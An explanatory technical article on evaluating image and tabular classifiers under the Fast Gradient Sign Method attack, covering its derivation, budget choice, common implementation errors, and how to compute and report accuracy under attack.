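# Measuring and Reporting Accuracy Under FGSM Attack, and Setting Acceptance Thresholds

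## What FGSM does and what accuracy under it measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer. The model is usually an image classifier, and a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is among the oldest ways to make such inputs and among those that need the least computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it, and many people still start with it. Inkawhich's *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial in the documentation of the deep-learning library PyTorch, runs FGSM against a classifier of handwritten digits at a series of strengths and tracks how accuracy falls. Testers often report the accuracy that remains after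 such an attack as a measure of robustness. How much that accuracy can show about robustness depends on what the attack does, so the derivation comes first.

### The attacker and the budget

A robustness figure needs a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls a threat model. In the standard FGSM test, the attacker wants any wrong label and has full access to the model, including its architecture and weights. Testers call this white-box access, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. The paper defends assuming full access by citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

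A perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker can change an input. FGSM measures the size of a change with the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single feature. For example, the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.02) has an L∞ norm of 0.1. The attacker may alter every feature at once, as long as none changes by more than ε. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 8/255, every pixel may shift by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

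The altered input must also be a valid input, so a pixel at 0.99 cannot go to 1.02. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) includes this constraint in its definition of an adversarial example, which must fool the model, stay within ε of the original and lie in the valid input range. Below, the permitted set of an input x means all the points within ε of x that lie in the valid input range.

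### Deriving the step

Training a network means computing how its loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) changes with the weights, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. In FGSM, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and instead computes how the loss changes with the input.

Let L(x, y) be the loss on input x with correct label y, and let g be its gradient with respect to x, with one component gᵢ per feature. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly linear:

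L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants to make the right-hand side as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Because the sum has a separate term for each feature and the limit applies to each feature separately, the problem splits into n tiny ones. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. Where gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. (Where gᵢ is zero the choice makes no difference to the approximation, and the sign function leaves the feature alone.) So the best perturbation is δ = ε·sign(g), and the predicted rise in loss is

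ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

that is, ε times the sum of the absolute gradient components. Clipping then brings the result back into the valid range:

x' = clip(x + ε·sign(∇L))

Clipping can make the predicted rise smaller, because some features then change by less than the full amount. It never makes a change exceed the budget, because it only moves features back towards their original values.

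The formula in the 2014 paper has no clipping step. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, lists clipping as an option. It also prints the FGSM update without the sign function. Implementing the update as printed would move each feature in proportion to its gradient, which is a different attack with a different perturbation size.

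The sign function makes the method suit an L∞ budget. This norm limits each feature's change separately, so moving one feature less doesn't let another move more. FGSM therefore moves a feature with a tiny gradient as far as one with a large gradient. The computation takes one backward pass through the network and no search.

### A linear example

Take a classifier with three features that computes a score w·x + b and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Let w = (2, −3, 1) and b = −0.5, and let the input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) belong to the positive class. The score is

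2(0.5) − 3(0.2) + 1(0.4) − 0.5 = 0.3

and the classifier is right.

The attacker raises the loss by lowering the score, so each feature moves against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.1, x' = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and every value is still between 0 and 1. The new score is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.3. The score has dropped by ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 6 = 0.6), which flips the predicted class. The original score of 0.3 falls to zero at ε = 0.3 / 6 = 0.05, and any larger ε causes an error.

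Random changes of the same size are much less effective. If each feature moves up or down by 0.1 at random, only two of the eight possible combinations push the score below zero. The difference grows quickly with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, where n is the number of features, even though no feature changes by more than ε. Random noise with a mean of zero does not shift the score on average. An image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so many tiny changes can add up to a large shift in the score.

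FGSM is the strongest possible attack on this classifier within the budget. No perturbation within the budget can lower a linear score by more than ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and FGSM lowers it by exactly that much. So if FGSM fails to flip an input, no other perturbation within the budget will. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same observation for logistic regression, the standard two-class linear model. Their model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

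Suppose the example uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)) for a positive input. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.26, but it actually rises by 0.30 because the loss curves. The direction of the perturbation is still optimal. The loss always grows as the score falls, so the perturbation that minimises the score also maximises the loss.

### Why a deep network is different

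That guarantee already weakens for a linear model with three or more classes, because each class has its own weight vector. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation usually cannot line up with all of them.

In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input, but FGSM computes it only at x and then takes one full-size step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe FGSM as a one-step attempt to find the point in the permitted set where the loss is highest. When they searched that set more thoroughly, some of the adversarial perturbations they found pointed against the gradient at the original input. The overall correlation with the gradient also weakened as the perturbations grew.

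Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's outputs along the FGSM direction for one digit and found them conspicuously piecewise linear, with wrong answers stable over a wide range of ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a more systematic test. Many networks are linear within each of a great number of small regions, and the test counted the regions along a line. An input and its FGSM counterpart lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. The paper presents this as a falsification of the linear explanation of adversarial examples. That seems somewhat too strong, since a path can cross many boundaries and bend only slightly at each. In practice, the slope at x can differ from the slope at x' whether or not the linear explanation holds, and FGSM cannot correct for the difference.

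### Four quantities

Four measures recur in any discussion of these tests.

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of unmodified test examples that the model classifies correctly.
- **Accuracy under attack** is the share of all test examples that the model still classifies correctly after a named attack with stated settings.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of initially correct examples that the attack turns into errors.
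- **True robust accuracy** is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

Under the second definition, an example that the model misclassifies before the attack also counts as wrong under attack. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input, so a reader comparing two attack success rates should check which convention each one follows.

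With the definitions above, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and FGSM causes it to misclassify 270 of those 900. Clean accuracy is 90%, the attack success rate is 30%, and accuracy under attack is 63%. Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% would give 70%, which overstates accuracy under attack by seven percentage points.

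True robust accuracy usually can't be computed. Unlike the other three, which need one or two predictions per example, it depends on every point in the permitted set, and for an image that set is far too large to search. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines true robust accuracy at ε as the share of test examples for which the smallest perturbation that causes an error is larger than ε. In the linear example, simple division gave the size of that perturbation as 0.05. For a deep network, attacks can only give an upper bound on it.

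### Why accuracy under attack is an upper bound

The argument takes one test example at a time. Suppose the model is correct at every point in the permitted set of x. The attacked input x' is one of those points, and so is x itself, so the model is correct at both. Every example that counts towards true robust accuracy therefore counts towards accuracy under attack. The reverse does not hold, because the model may be correct at x and x' and wrong somewhere else in the set. Averaged over the test set, this gives

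true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

The inequality holds for any attack whose output stays in the permitted set, including a broken attack that returns the input unchanged. In that case, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy.

A one-feature case shows how FGSM can miss an error within the budget. Let x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and suppose the model is correct everywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 except from 0.41 to 0.43. If the loss at 0.5 slopes upwards to the right, FGSM tests only the point 0.6, where the model is correct. The example therefore counts as correct under FGSM, despite the errors between 0.41 and 0.43.

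An adversarial example within the budget proves that the model fails on that input, but a failed attack does not prove that no such example exists. If all we know is that a model keeps 70% accuracy under FGSM, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 70%.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts evaluation under attack with ordinary testing. The average loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of expected loss, so its errors go in both directions and shrink as the test set grows. The loss under an attack is biased in the model's favour, and adding test examples makes the measurement more precise without reducing that bias.

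The bias can be very large. Uesato and colleagues took defences that had done well in their original evaluations and attacked them with stronger methods. PixelDefend, a defence for small colour images, fell from 75% accuracy to below 10% at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. A denoising defence for ImageNet photographs fell from 75% to zero at a budget of 2. An adversarially trained model (one trained on attacked inputs) had the lowest original accuracy of the three, at 47%, but lost almost none of it. Because the datasets and budgets differ, this ranking is only a rough comparison. The usually suspected cause of such large drops is gradient masking, where a model's gradients fail to point towards adversarial examples that exist.

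### Tighter bounds

Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest bound is the most informative, and testers use stronger attacks to lower it. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of FGSM's single large step. It recomputes the gradient after each step and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. Testers usually start it from a random point near x.

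Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks: two automated versions of PGD with different loss functions, a method that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and a random search that uses no gradients. An example counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. RobustBench, which Scionis and colleagues describe as a common state-of-the-art benchmark of robust models, relies on AutoAttack for its ranking. Small projects now go beyond FGSM too. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a comparison deliberately kept small and accessible to students, includes PGD alongside FGSM to avoid relying on a single attack.

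Accuracy under attack is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, even when the attack is stronger than FGSM. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends combining several attacks example by example, and still calls the resulting error rate a lower bound on the true worst-case error. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels its results as upper bounds on robust accuracy. It also shows that the bound from a PGD attack can be loose, reporting a gap of over 22% between that bound and the one from its new attack for one adversarially trained MNIST classifier.

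Attacks give only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer on a given example. The share of examples with such a proof is the certified accuracy, and for a few models it comes close to the attack result. Croce and Hein evaluated an MNIST model with a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, which places true robust accuracy within a 0.64-point range. The model's original paper had reported 96.38% from its own attacks, a valid upper bound but at least 2.42 points too high. Most models have no useful lower bound, only the upper bound from attacks.

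### The original results, and what they were for

Goodfellow and colleagues developed FGSM from their explanation of adversarial examples, not as a robustness test. They argued that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear models, whereas a common guess at the time was that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In their view, linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to produce the effect. If a perturbation derived from a linear approximation reliably fools a deep network, the network must be fairly close to linear in the relevant direction. FGSM was also fast enough to make training on adversarial examples practical.

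The paper's main MNIST results, shown below, use ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Error rate under FGSM | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier (linear, ten classes) | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Maxout network, ordinary training | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| Maxout network, adversarial training | 17.9% | 82.1% |

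The training loss for the adversarially trained network gave equal weight to clean digits and FGSM versions of them, which the training procedure regenerated continually as the network changed. The network was also larger than the original, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, so the drop in error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% does not isolate the effect of the training. Random noise did not work as a substitute for FGSM examples, since maxout networks trained on two kinds of noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM.

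These figures are historical, and the paper claimed only that the trained network had become "somewhat resistant". Five years later, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that FGSM was "never intended to be a strong attack" for evaluating robustness and should never be the only attack in an evaluation.

The 2014 paper contains a small demonstration of why. The 17.9% error rate comes from perturbations computed with the adversarially trained network's own gradients. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested the same network on digits perturbed with the original network's gradients, its error rate was 19.6%. The attack that didn't use the model's gradients was therefore slightly more effective than FGSM with full access to the model, and it lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy from 82.1% to 80.4%.

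## Choosing the perturbation and running the attack correctly

Most mistakes in an FGSM test don't stop the code from running. They usually weaken the attack, which raises accuracy under attack and makes the model look more robust than it is.

### Choosing ε

The budget ε must be small enough that no permitted perturbation changes the correct label. Otherwise, if a perturbation really turns a 3 into an 8, the test counts a model's correct answer of "8" as an error. Carlini and colleagues give this as the reason for limiting attacks to small changes, and add that the right norm and size depend on the task. For example, altered malware must still work as malware, but the size of the change may not matter.

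The usual L∞ budgets, on pixel values from 0 to 1, are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 budgets to train and attack their models, and later work kept them so that results would be comparable. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), for example, compares published defences at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

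The evidence that these budgets preserve the label is mostly informal. Inkawhich plots a few attacked digits at each strength and judges that the changes start to show at 0.15 and are obvious at 0.3, though a person can still read every digit. Carlini and colleagues agree that people can often read MNIST digits under noise of size 0.3, but say that noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The difference makes sense because a white stroke on a black background keeps some contrast even after both move 0.3 towards each other, while a photograph depends on much finer differences in brightness. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 0.03, far below 0.2. These judgements don't carry over to a new dataset, so the tester should look at attacked examples from that dataset and ask people to label them.

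A budget of 0.5 is meaningless for any image dataset. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the attacker can turn any image into the same grey square. The model gives that square a single label, which can be right for only one class. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Accuracy measured under FGSM may still be well above 10%, because FGSM tests only one point per image, and that point is rarely the grey square.

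The same argument limits ε for any dataset. If two examples with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, the point halfway between them is within ε of both, and any label the model gives that point is wrong for at least one of them. Before fixing ε, a tester can compute the smallest distance between examples with different labels and keep ε below half of it. This rules out some values of ε that are too large but doesn't prove that a smaller value is safe, since the dataset doesn't contain every possible image.

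### Keeping ε in the right units

Networks rarely receive raw pixels. A typical pipeline scales them to the range 0 to 1, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation σ. If the attack runs after that step, a change of ε in the network's input is a change of only εσ in the pixels. With σ = 0.25, a stated budget of 8/255 becomes

(8/255) × 0.25 = 2/255

so the attacker gets a quarter of the budget that the tester reports. This error is hard to notice. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the gradient, so the perturbation still points the right way and accuracy still falls as ε grows, only four times more slowly.

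Published values of ε are not always in pixel units. A tutorial for Captum, a library for interpreting PyTorch models, runs FGSM with ε = 0.16 on inputs rescaled to between −1 and 1, which is 0.08 in pixel units, or about 20/255. The tutorial then runs PGD on the raw image with a budget of 0.13, which is a smaller number but a larger perturbation in pixel units. It also has the network classify the result without rescaling it, so the network receives an input on a different scale from its training data. The best-known picture in the field, in which Goodfellow and colleagues turn a panda into a "gibbon" with ε = 0.007, also uses the network's input scale. They explain the value as the smallest step of an 8-bit image after conversion to that scale. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly two steps.

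If the model takes normalised inputs, the tester can either divide ε by σ separately for each colour channel and convert the clipping limits to normalised units, or make normalisation the first layer of the model so that the attack works directly on pixels. The second option is less error-prone. Either way, the tester should measure the largest pixel difference between each attacked image and its original on the 0–255 scale. At ε = 8/255, it should be 8 for nearly every image.

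The opposite error is to apply 8/255 to pixels that still run from 0 to 255. Each pixel then changes by about 0.03 of a brightness step, and saving the image in an 8-bit format erases the change.

The clipping limits must also match the input range. If inputs run from −1 to 1, clipping to the range 0 to 1 would raise every pixel darker than mid-grey to mid-grey, and accuracy would probably drop even at ε = 0. This is one reason to include zero in the list of budgets, as Inkawhich does, since accuracy at ε = 0 must equal clean accuracy exactly. Leaving out clipping makes the attack too strong, because some of the altered inputs are no longer possible images. This error is visible in the smallest and largest values of the attacked batch.

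### Budgets for tabular data

Unlike pixels, the columns of a table have different scales. For a loan applicant aged 40 with an income of 50,000, FGSM with ε = 1 can change the age to 41 and the income to 50,001, which is hardly a change. With ε = 1,000, the income changes by a plausible amount, but the age becomes 1,040 or −960.

Dividing each column by its standard deviation helps, but only partly. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, give income as an example of a skewed feature. A tenth of a standard deviation may be trivial to a high earner and a large part of a low earner's income. A better solution is to give each feature its own budget εᵢ, based on what an attacker could plausibly change:

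x'ᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

This is still the best perturbation under the linear approximation, and the predicted rise in loss is now the sum of εᵢ|gᵢ|. A feature that the attacker can't change, such as date of birth, gets a budget of zero.

A perturbation can stay within its budget and still produce an invalid record. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) reviews the constraints used in earlier work, including the type and range of each feature and the relations between features. For instance, a monthly repayment has to match the size and term of the loan. *TabularBench* (2024) notes that attacks designed for tables often ignore feature types, and that those that handle categorical features still tend to ignore relations between features.

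One approach is to repair the record after the step. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) rounds whole-number features back towards their original values. Suppose an applicant has 3 dependants and the budget for that feature is 0.7. FGSM gives 3.7. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give 4, which exceeds the budget, so the repair rounds back to 3. If a formula determines a feature from others, the repair recomputes it.

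Categorical features are harder to perturb because most models represent a category as a set of columns, with a 1 in one column and 0 in the rest. FGSM with ε = 0.1 might turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which isn't a category. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) repairs such a feature by setting its highest column to 1 and the others to 0. With FGSM at any ε below 0.5, this repair always restores the original category, because the active column stays above 0.5 and the others stay below it, so the test never attacks the categorical features. If the threat model lets the attacker change a category, the tester has to try the permitted swaps directly.

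This makes a low attack success rate harder to interpret. *CaFA* (2025) describes earlier work that built validity constraints into its attacks, found few successful examples and concluded that the constraints make models more robust. That is partly true, because constraints remove points from the permitted set, so true robust accuracy can only rise or stay the same. But a repair step that undoes the perturbation also lowers the success rate, and the success rate alone can't separate the two effects. *CaFA* uses a repair step designed to satisfy the constraints while keeping the misclassification.

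Some records may still be invalid after repair. The TabularBench benchmark filters them out, according to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review. Silva and colleagues' tool, AURORA, instead reduces the weight of unrealistic examples, so that one at twice the permitted distance counts for a tenth. The result is a severity score rather than a share of examples. For accuracy under attack as defined here, an invalid record should count as a failed attack, and the model should be scored on its answer to the original input.

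### Preparing the model and computing the gradient

The model should be in evaluation mode before the attack starts. Dropout switches off random units on each pass during training, and Inkawhich's code disables it for the test. If it stays on, the gradient and the prediction vary from pass to pass, and clean accuracy usually drops. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using the current batch's statistics in training mode and stored averages in evaluation mode. In training mode, the prediction for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch, and the attacked images alter the model by changing its stored averages. To detect either problem, the tester can classify the same clean images twice, grouped into different batches, and once more after the attack. All three sets of predictions should match, apart from rare changes due to rounding.

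The gradient has to pass through the whole pipeline, including any resizing, denoising or rounding before the network. Rounding is a common source of error because a tiny change to its input usually leaves its output unchanged, which makes its gradient zero almost everywhere. FGSM then returns the original image, and accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. If the two figures are identical, the tester should check the gradient before concluding that the model is robust.

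Carlini and colleagues recommend replacing a non-differentiable component with a differentiable version where one exists. Otherwise, the tester can run the component normally in the forward pass and substitute an approximation in the backward pass, a technique called BPDA. For example, if a denoiser changes the image only slightly, the backward pass can treat the denoiser as the identity function. They also suggest adding the same component to an undefended model and checking that the attack still succeeds.

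The loss should use the true label. For an example that the model classifies correctly, the true and predicted labels are the same and the choice makes no difference. For a misclassified example, raising the loss on the predicted label pushes the input away from the wrong answer and sometimes into the right class. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong and the attack accidentally corrects 30 of them. Accuracy under attack is then three percentage points too high. Keeping every initially wrong example as wrong prevents this. (Using true labels in FGSM training can cause a separate problem, label leaking.)

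A related mistake is to pass the true label to an attack function in targeted mode. A targeted attack lowers the loss on the label it is given, which should be the wrong class that the attacker wants the model to predict. Given the true label, it makes the correct answer more likely, so accuracy rises above its clean value as ε grows, at least for small ε.

### When the gradient vanishes

FGSM can fail on a very confident model because of rounding alone. The linear classifier from the previous section, with w = (2, −3, 1) and b = −0.5, gives the example input a score of 0.3. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score is p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. Multiplying the weights and b by 100 leaves every decision the same, so the model is exactly as easy to attack as before. But the score rises to 30, and p then differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹³.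 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent such a small difference from 1, so the computer stores p as exactly 1. The computed derivative is then zero, and FGSM returns the input unchanged.

This rounding starts at a score of about 17 with 32-bit numbers, and about 8 with the 16-bit numbers that many people use to save time and memory. In a network with many classes, the gradient may be nonzero but point in a distorted direction, because rounding removes the correct class's contribution and leaves the rest. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu (2025) identifies rounding and underflow (a number too small for the format becoming zero) as main causes of overestimated robustness when attacks use the standard cross-entropy loss. Yu proposes a loss with a scaling factor chosen to minimise these errors, and reports that it makes attacks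 stronger on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Simpler remedies are to compute the gradient in 64-bit arithmetic, or to use a loss based on the gap between the raw score of the correct class and the highest raw score among the other classes. This loss doesn't flatten out as confidence grows. Changing the loss can change the direction of the perturbation when there are more than two classes, so the description of the attack should state which loss was used.

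Batch size can have a similar effect. PyTorch and TensorFlow average the loss over a batch by default, which divides each image's gradient by the number of images. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so this division matters only when it rounds a component to zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, a component of 0.000002 is representable, but dividing it by 128 gives zero. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) traces weaker attacks to this averaging and repeats its experiments in 16-bit precision to connect the weakening to vanishing gradients. Summing the loss avoids the division. If accuracy under attack changes with batch size, the averaging and batch normalisation are among the first things to check. The share of gradient components that are exactly zero is also worth recording.

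### The L2 variant

Some tests limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (its L2 norm) instead of the change to each feature. Features then share one budget, and moving one feature less does let another move more. The perturbation that most raises the linear approximation is

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

which follows the gradient itself and raises the predicted loss by ε‖g‖₂. Many libraries call this the Fast Gradient Method, or FGM, because it has no sign function.

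L∞ and L2 budgets aren't interchangeable. If FGSM moves all n features by ε, the perturbation has L2 length ε√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to 1.74, whereas the usual L2 budget is 0.5. For MNIST, an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 length of up to 8.4. An L2 budget of 8.4 would be far too large, because the median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, according to Carlini and colleagues.

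The most likely coding error is to compute ‖g‖₂ over the whole batch instead of separately for each image. With 100 images whose gradients are about equally large, each perturbation is then about a tenth as long as intended. Measuring the length of every perturbation is a way to detect this, though clipping can legitimately make some of them shorter than ε. The code also needs to handle zero gradients separately, because the formula divides by the gradient's length.

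### Models without gradients

A decision tree passes each input through a series of yes-or-no splits. A tiny change to a feature nearly always leaves the output the same, so FGSM has no useful gradient to follow. The same is true of forests and boosted trees, which are common on tabular data. Testers usually solve this by training a surrogate, a differentiable model such as a small neural network, to imitate the target model. They compute FGSM perturbations with the surrogate's gradient and then measure the target's accuracy on the altered inputs.

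Attacking a surrogate works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that inputs that fool one model often fool another. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data, and report that examples that fool several surrogates at once transfer better. It also makes sense to train the surrogate on the target's predictions instead of the true labels, so that it learns the target's mistakes.

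The result is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy, but the bound gets looser as the surrogate gets worse. A surrogate that has learned nothing produces perturbations no better than random noise, and the target keeps most of its accuracy. A developer who wants a high figure therefore benefits from a bad surrogate, so the surrogate's fit has to appear next to the result.

A surrogate that agrees with the target model on clean inputs may not share its weaknesses under attack. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a boosted-tree model on 95% of clean test examples, but under FGSM the surrogate's accuracy falls to 12% while the trees keep 84%. The two models must then disagree on at least 72% of the altered inputs. The attack has found weaknesses in the surrogate that the trees mostly don't share, and we don't know whether the trees have others within the budget. A useful report therefore gives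 the agreement on both clean and altered inputs, along with the surrogate's accuracy under attack.

Attacks that need only the target's predictions can be used to check results from a surrogate. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) adapts two of them, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, to tabular constraints and runs them alongside surrogate-based gradient attacks. If such an attack lowers accuracy well below the surrogate-based figure at the same budget, the surrogate-based attack missed errors.

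### Testing the implementation

The linear classifier is a good unit test because the right answer is known exactly. The table shows what the attack returns for x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) with ε = 0.1 and the logistic loss, and what it returns with some common faults.

| Version of the attack | Altered input | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct FGSM | (0.400, 0.300, 0.300) | −0.300 |
| Step in the wrong direction | (0.600, 0.100, 0.500) | 0.900 |
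| ε applied after dividing by σ = 0.25 | (0.475, 0.225, 0.375) | 0.150 |
| Sign function missing | (0.415, 0.328, 0.357) | −0.296 |
| Correct L2 variant | (0.447, 0.280, 0.373) | −0.074 |

The version without the sign function flips the prediction and produces almost exactly the right score, but it changes the second feature by 0.128, which exceeds the budget. A test that checks only the label or the score would miss this error, so the test should check the altered input itself.

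Two further cases test clipping and saturation. For clipping, the input (0.6, 0.1, 0.05) should become (0.5, 0.2, 0), with a score of −0.1. Without clipping, the third feature would be −0.05. For saturation, multiplying the weights and b by 100 should leave every altered input in the FGSM row unchanged. If the attack returns the original input instead, its gradient has vanished.

The next check is to compare two libraries on the real model. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. For each fixed-budget attack, they searched for the smallest ε that fooled the model on each image. They then scored every attack by "optimality", which compares the attack's results over a range of budgets with the best results from any tested attack. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better.

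The L∞ version of FGSM had identical optimality and success rates in five libraries on all five CIFAR-10 models, so a discrepancy between libraries almost certainly comes from a bug or a difference in settings. The L2 versions differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. FGSM was consistent but weak, with an average optimality of 62.9%, compared with 97.6% for the best L∞ attack. Cinà and colleagues list it among the worst performers.

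More complicated attacks varied far more between implementations. APGD, the automated version of PGD in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% with its original code under the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and 26% in the library ART. Cinà and colleagues trace much of the gap to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the benchmark's limit on passes through the model. Extra starts would normally help without that limit, so ART's low score partly reflects the benchmark's rules. On ImageNet under the L∞ norm, APGD scored 97% in the library AdvLib and 39.1% with its original code, and the two versions used different loss functions by default.

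One attack in their results failed silently. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, and its success rate was 5.2%, about what the model's ordinary errors would produce. The same row lists an optimality of 66%, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that never computed a gradient, so the pass counts are better evidence. In a separate run with one image per batch, the TorchAttacks version was among the best attacks. The follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), advises practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it. Published benchmarks have had faults of this kind too, such as the one in DEEPSEC's FGSM.

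Two libraries will return the same wrong answer if the tester gives both the same wrongly scaled inputs or the same model in training mode, so agreement between them doesn't rule out these errors. A positive control, an ordinary undefended model that the attack ought to break, can catch some of them. The tester runs it through the same data loader, preprocessing and arithmetic as the model under test. In the Captum tutorial, FGSM reduces the accuracy of a small undefended CIFAR-10 classifier from 57.2% (289 of 505 images) to 3.0% (15 of 505). The tutorial's ε of 0.15 is about 19/255 in pixel units, so the drop should be smaller at 8/255.

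If the undefended model keeps most of its accuracy at a standard budget, the most likely explanation is that the attack is broken. When the model under test has several unusual components, Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the ones meant as defences and attacking what remains. If the reduced model still looks robust, one of its components is probably interfering with the attack.

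## Computing the numbers and combining them across examples, attacks and runs

For each test image, a correct FGSM run shows whether the model classifies the altered image correctly. Every figure in a robustness report summarises these results, and the way a tester combines them can matter as much as the attack. In one example below, the same ten results give either 60% or 20%, depending on how they are combined. Testers should therefore save the result for every image, not only the total.

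### One model, several figures

The model from the first section classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and still gets 630 of those 900 right under FGSM. These counts are enough to compute all the usual measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | 630 / 1,000 | 63% |
| Accuracy over initially correct examples | 630 / 900 | 70% |
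| Attack success rate | 270 / 900 | 30% |
| Absolute drop | 90% − 63% | 27 points |
| Retained share of clean accuracy | 63% / 90% | 70% |

The retained share equals accuracy over initially correct examples only if every initially wrong example stays wrong. If the attack accidentally corrects 20 of the other 100 images and the tester counts them as right, the retained share rises to 72.2%, while accuracy over initially correct examples stays at 70%.

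HEART, a library for testing models under attack, defines two measures in its *Evaluation Metrics* page. "Robust performance" covers all samples, and "adversarial performance" covers only those that the model classified correctly before the attack. The model above therefore has a robust accuracy of 63% and an adversarial accuracy of 70%. (HEART's "robust accuracy" is accuracy under one attack, not true robust accuracy.) The page recommends subtracting either figure from clean accuracy as an indication of robustness. Subtracting robust accuracy gives the 27-point drop. Subtracting adversarial accuracy gives 20 points, which has no clear meaning because the two percentages have different denominators. An attack that returned every image unchanged would leave adversarial accuracy at 100%, and the "drop" would be minus 10 points. Adversarial accuracy is always 100% before the attack, so the loss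 to report is 30 points, which is the attack success rate.

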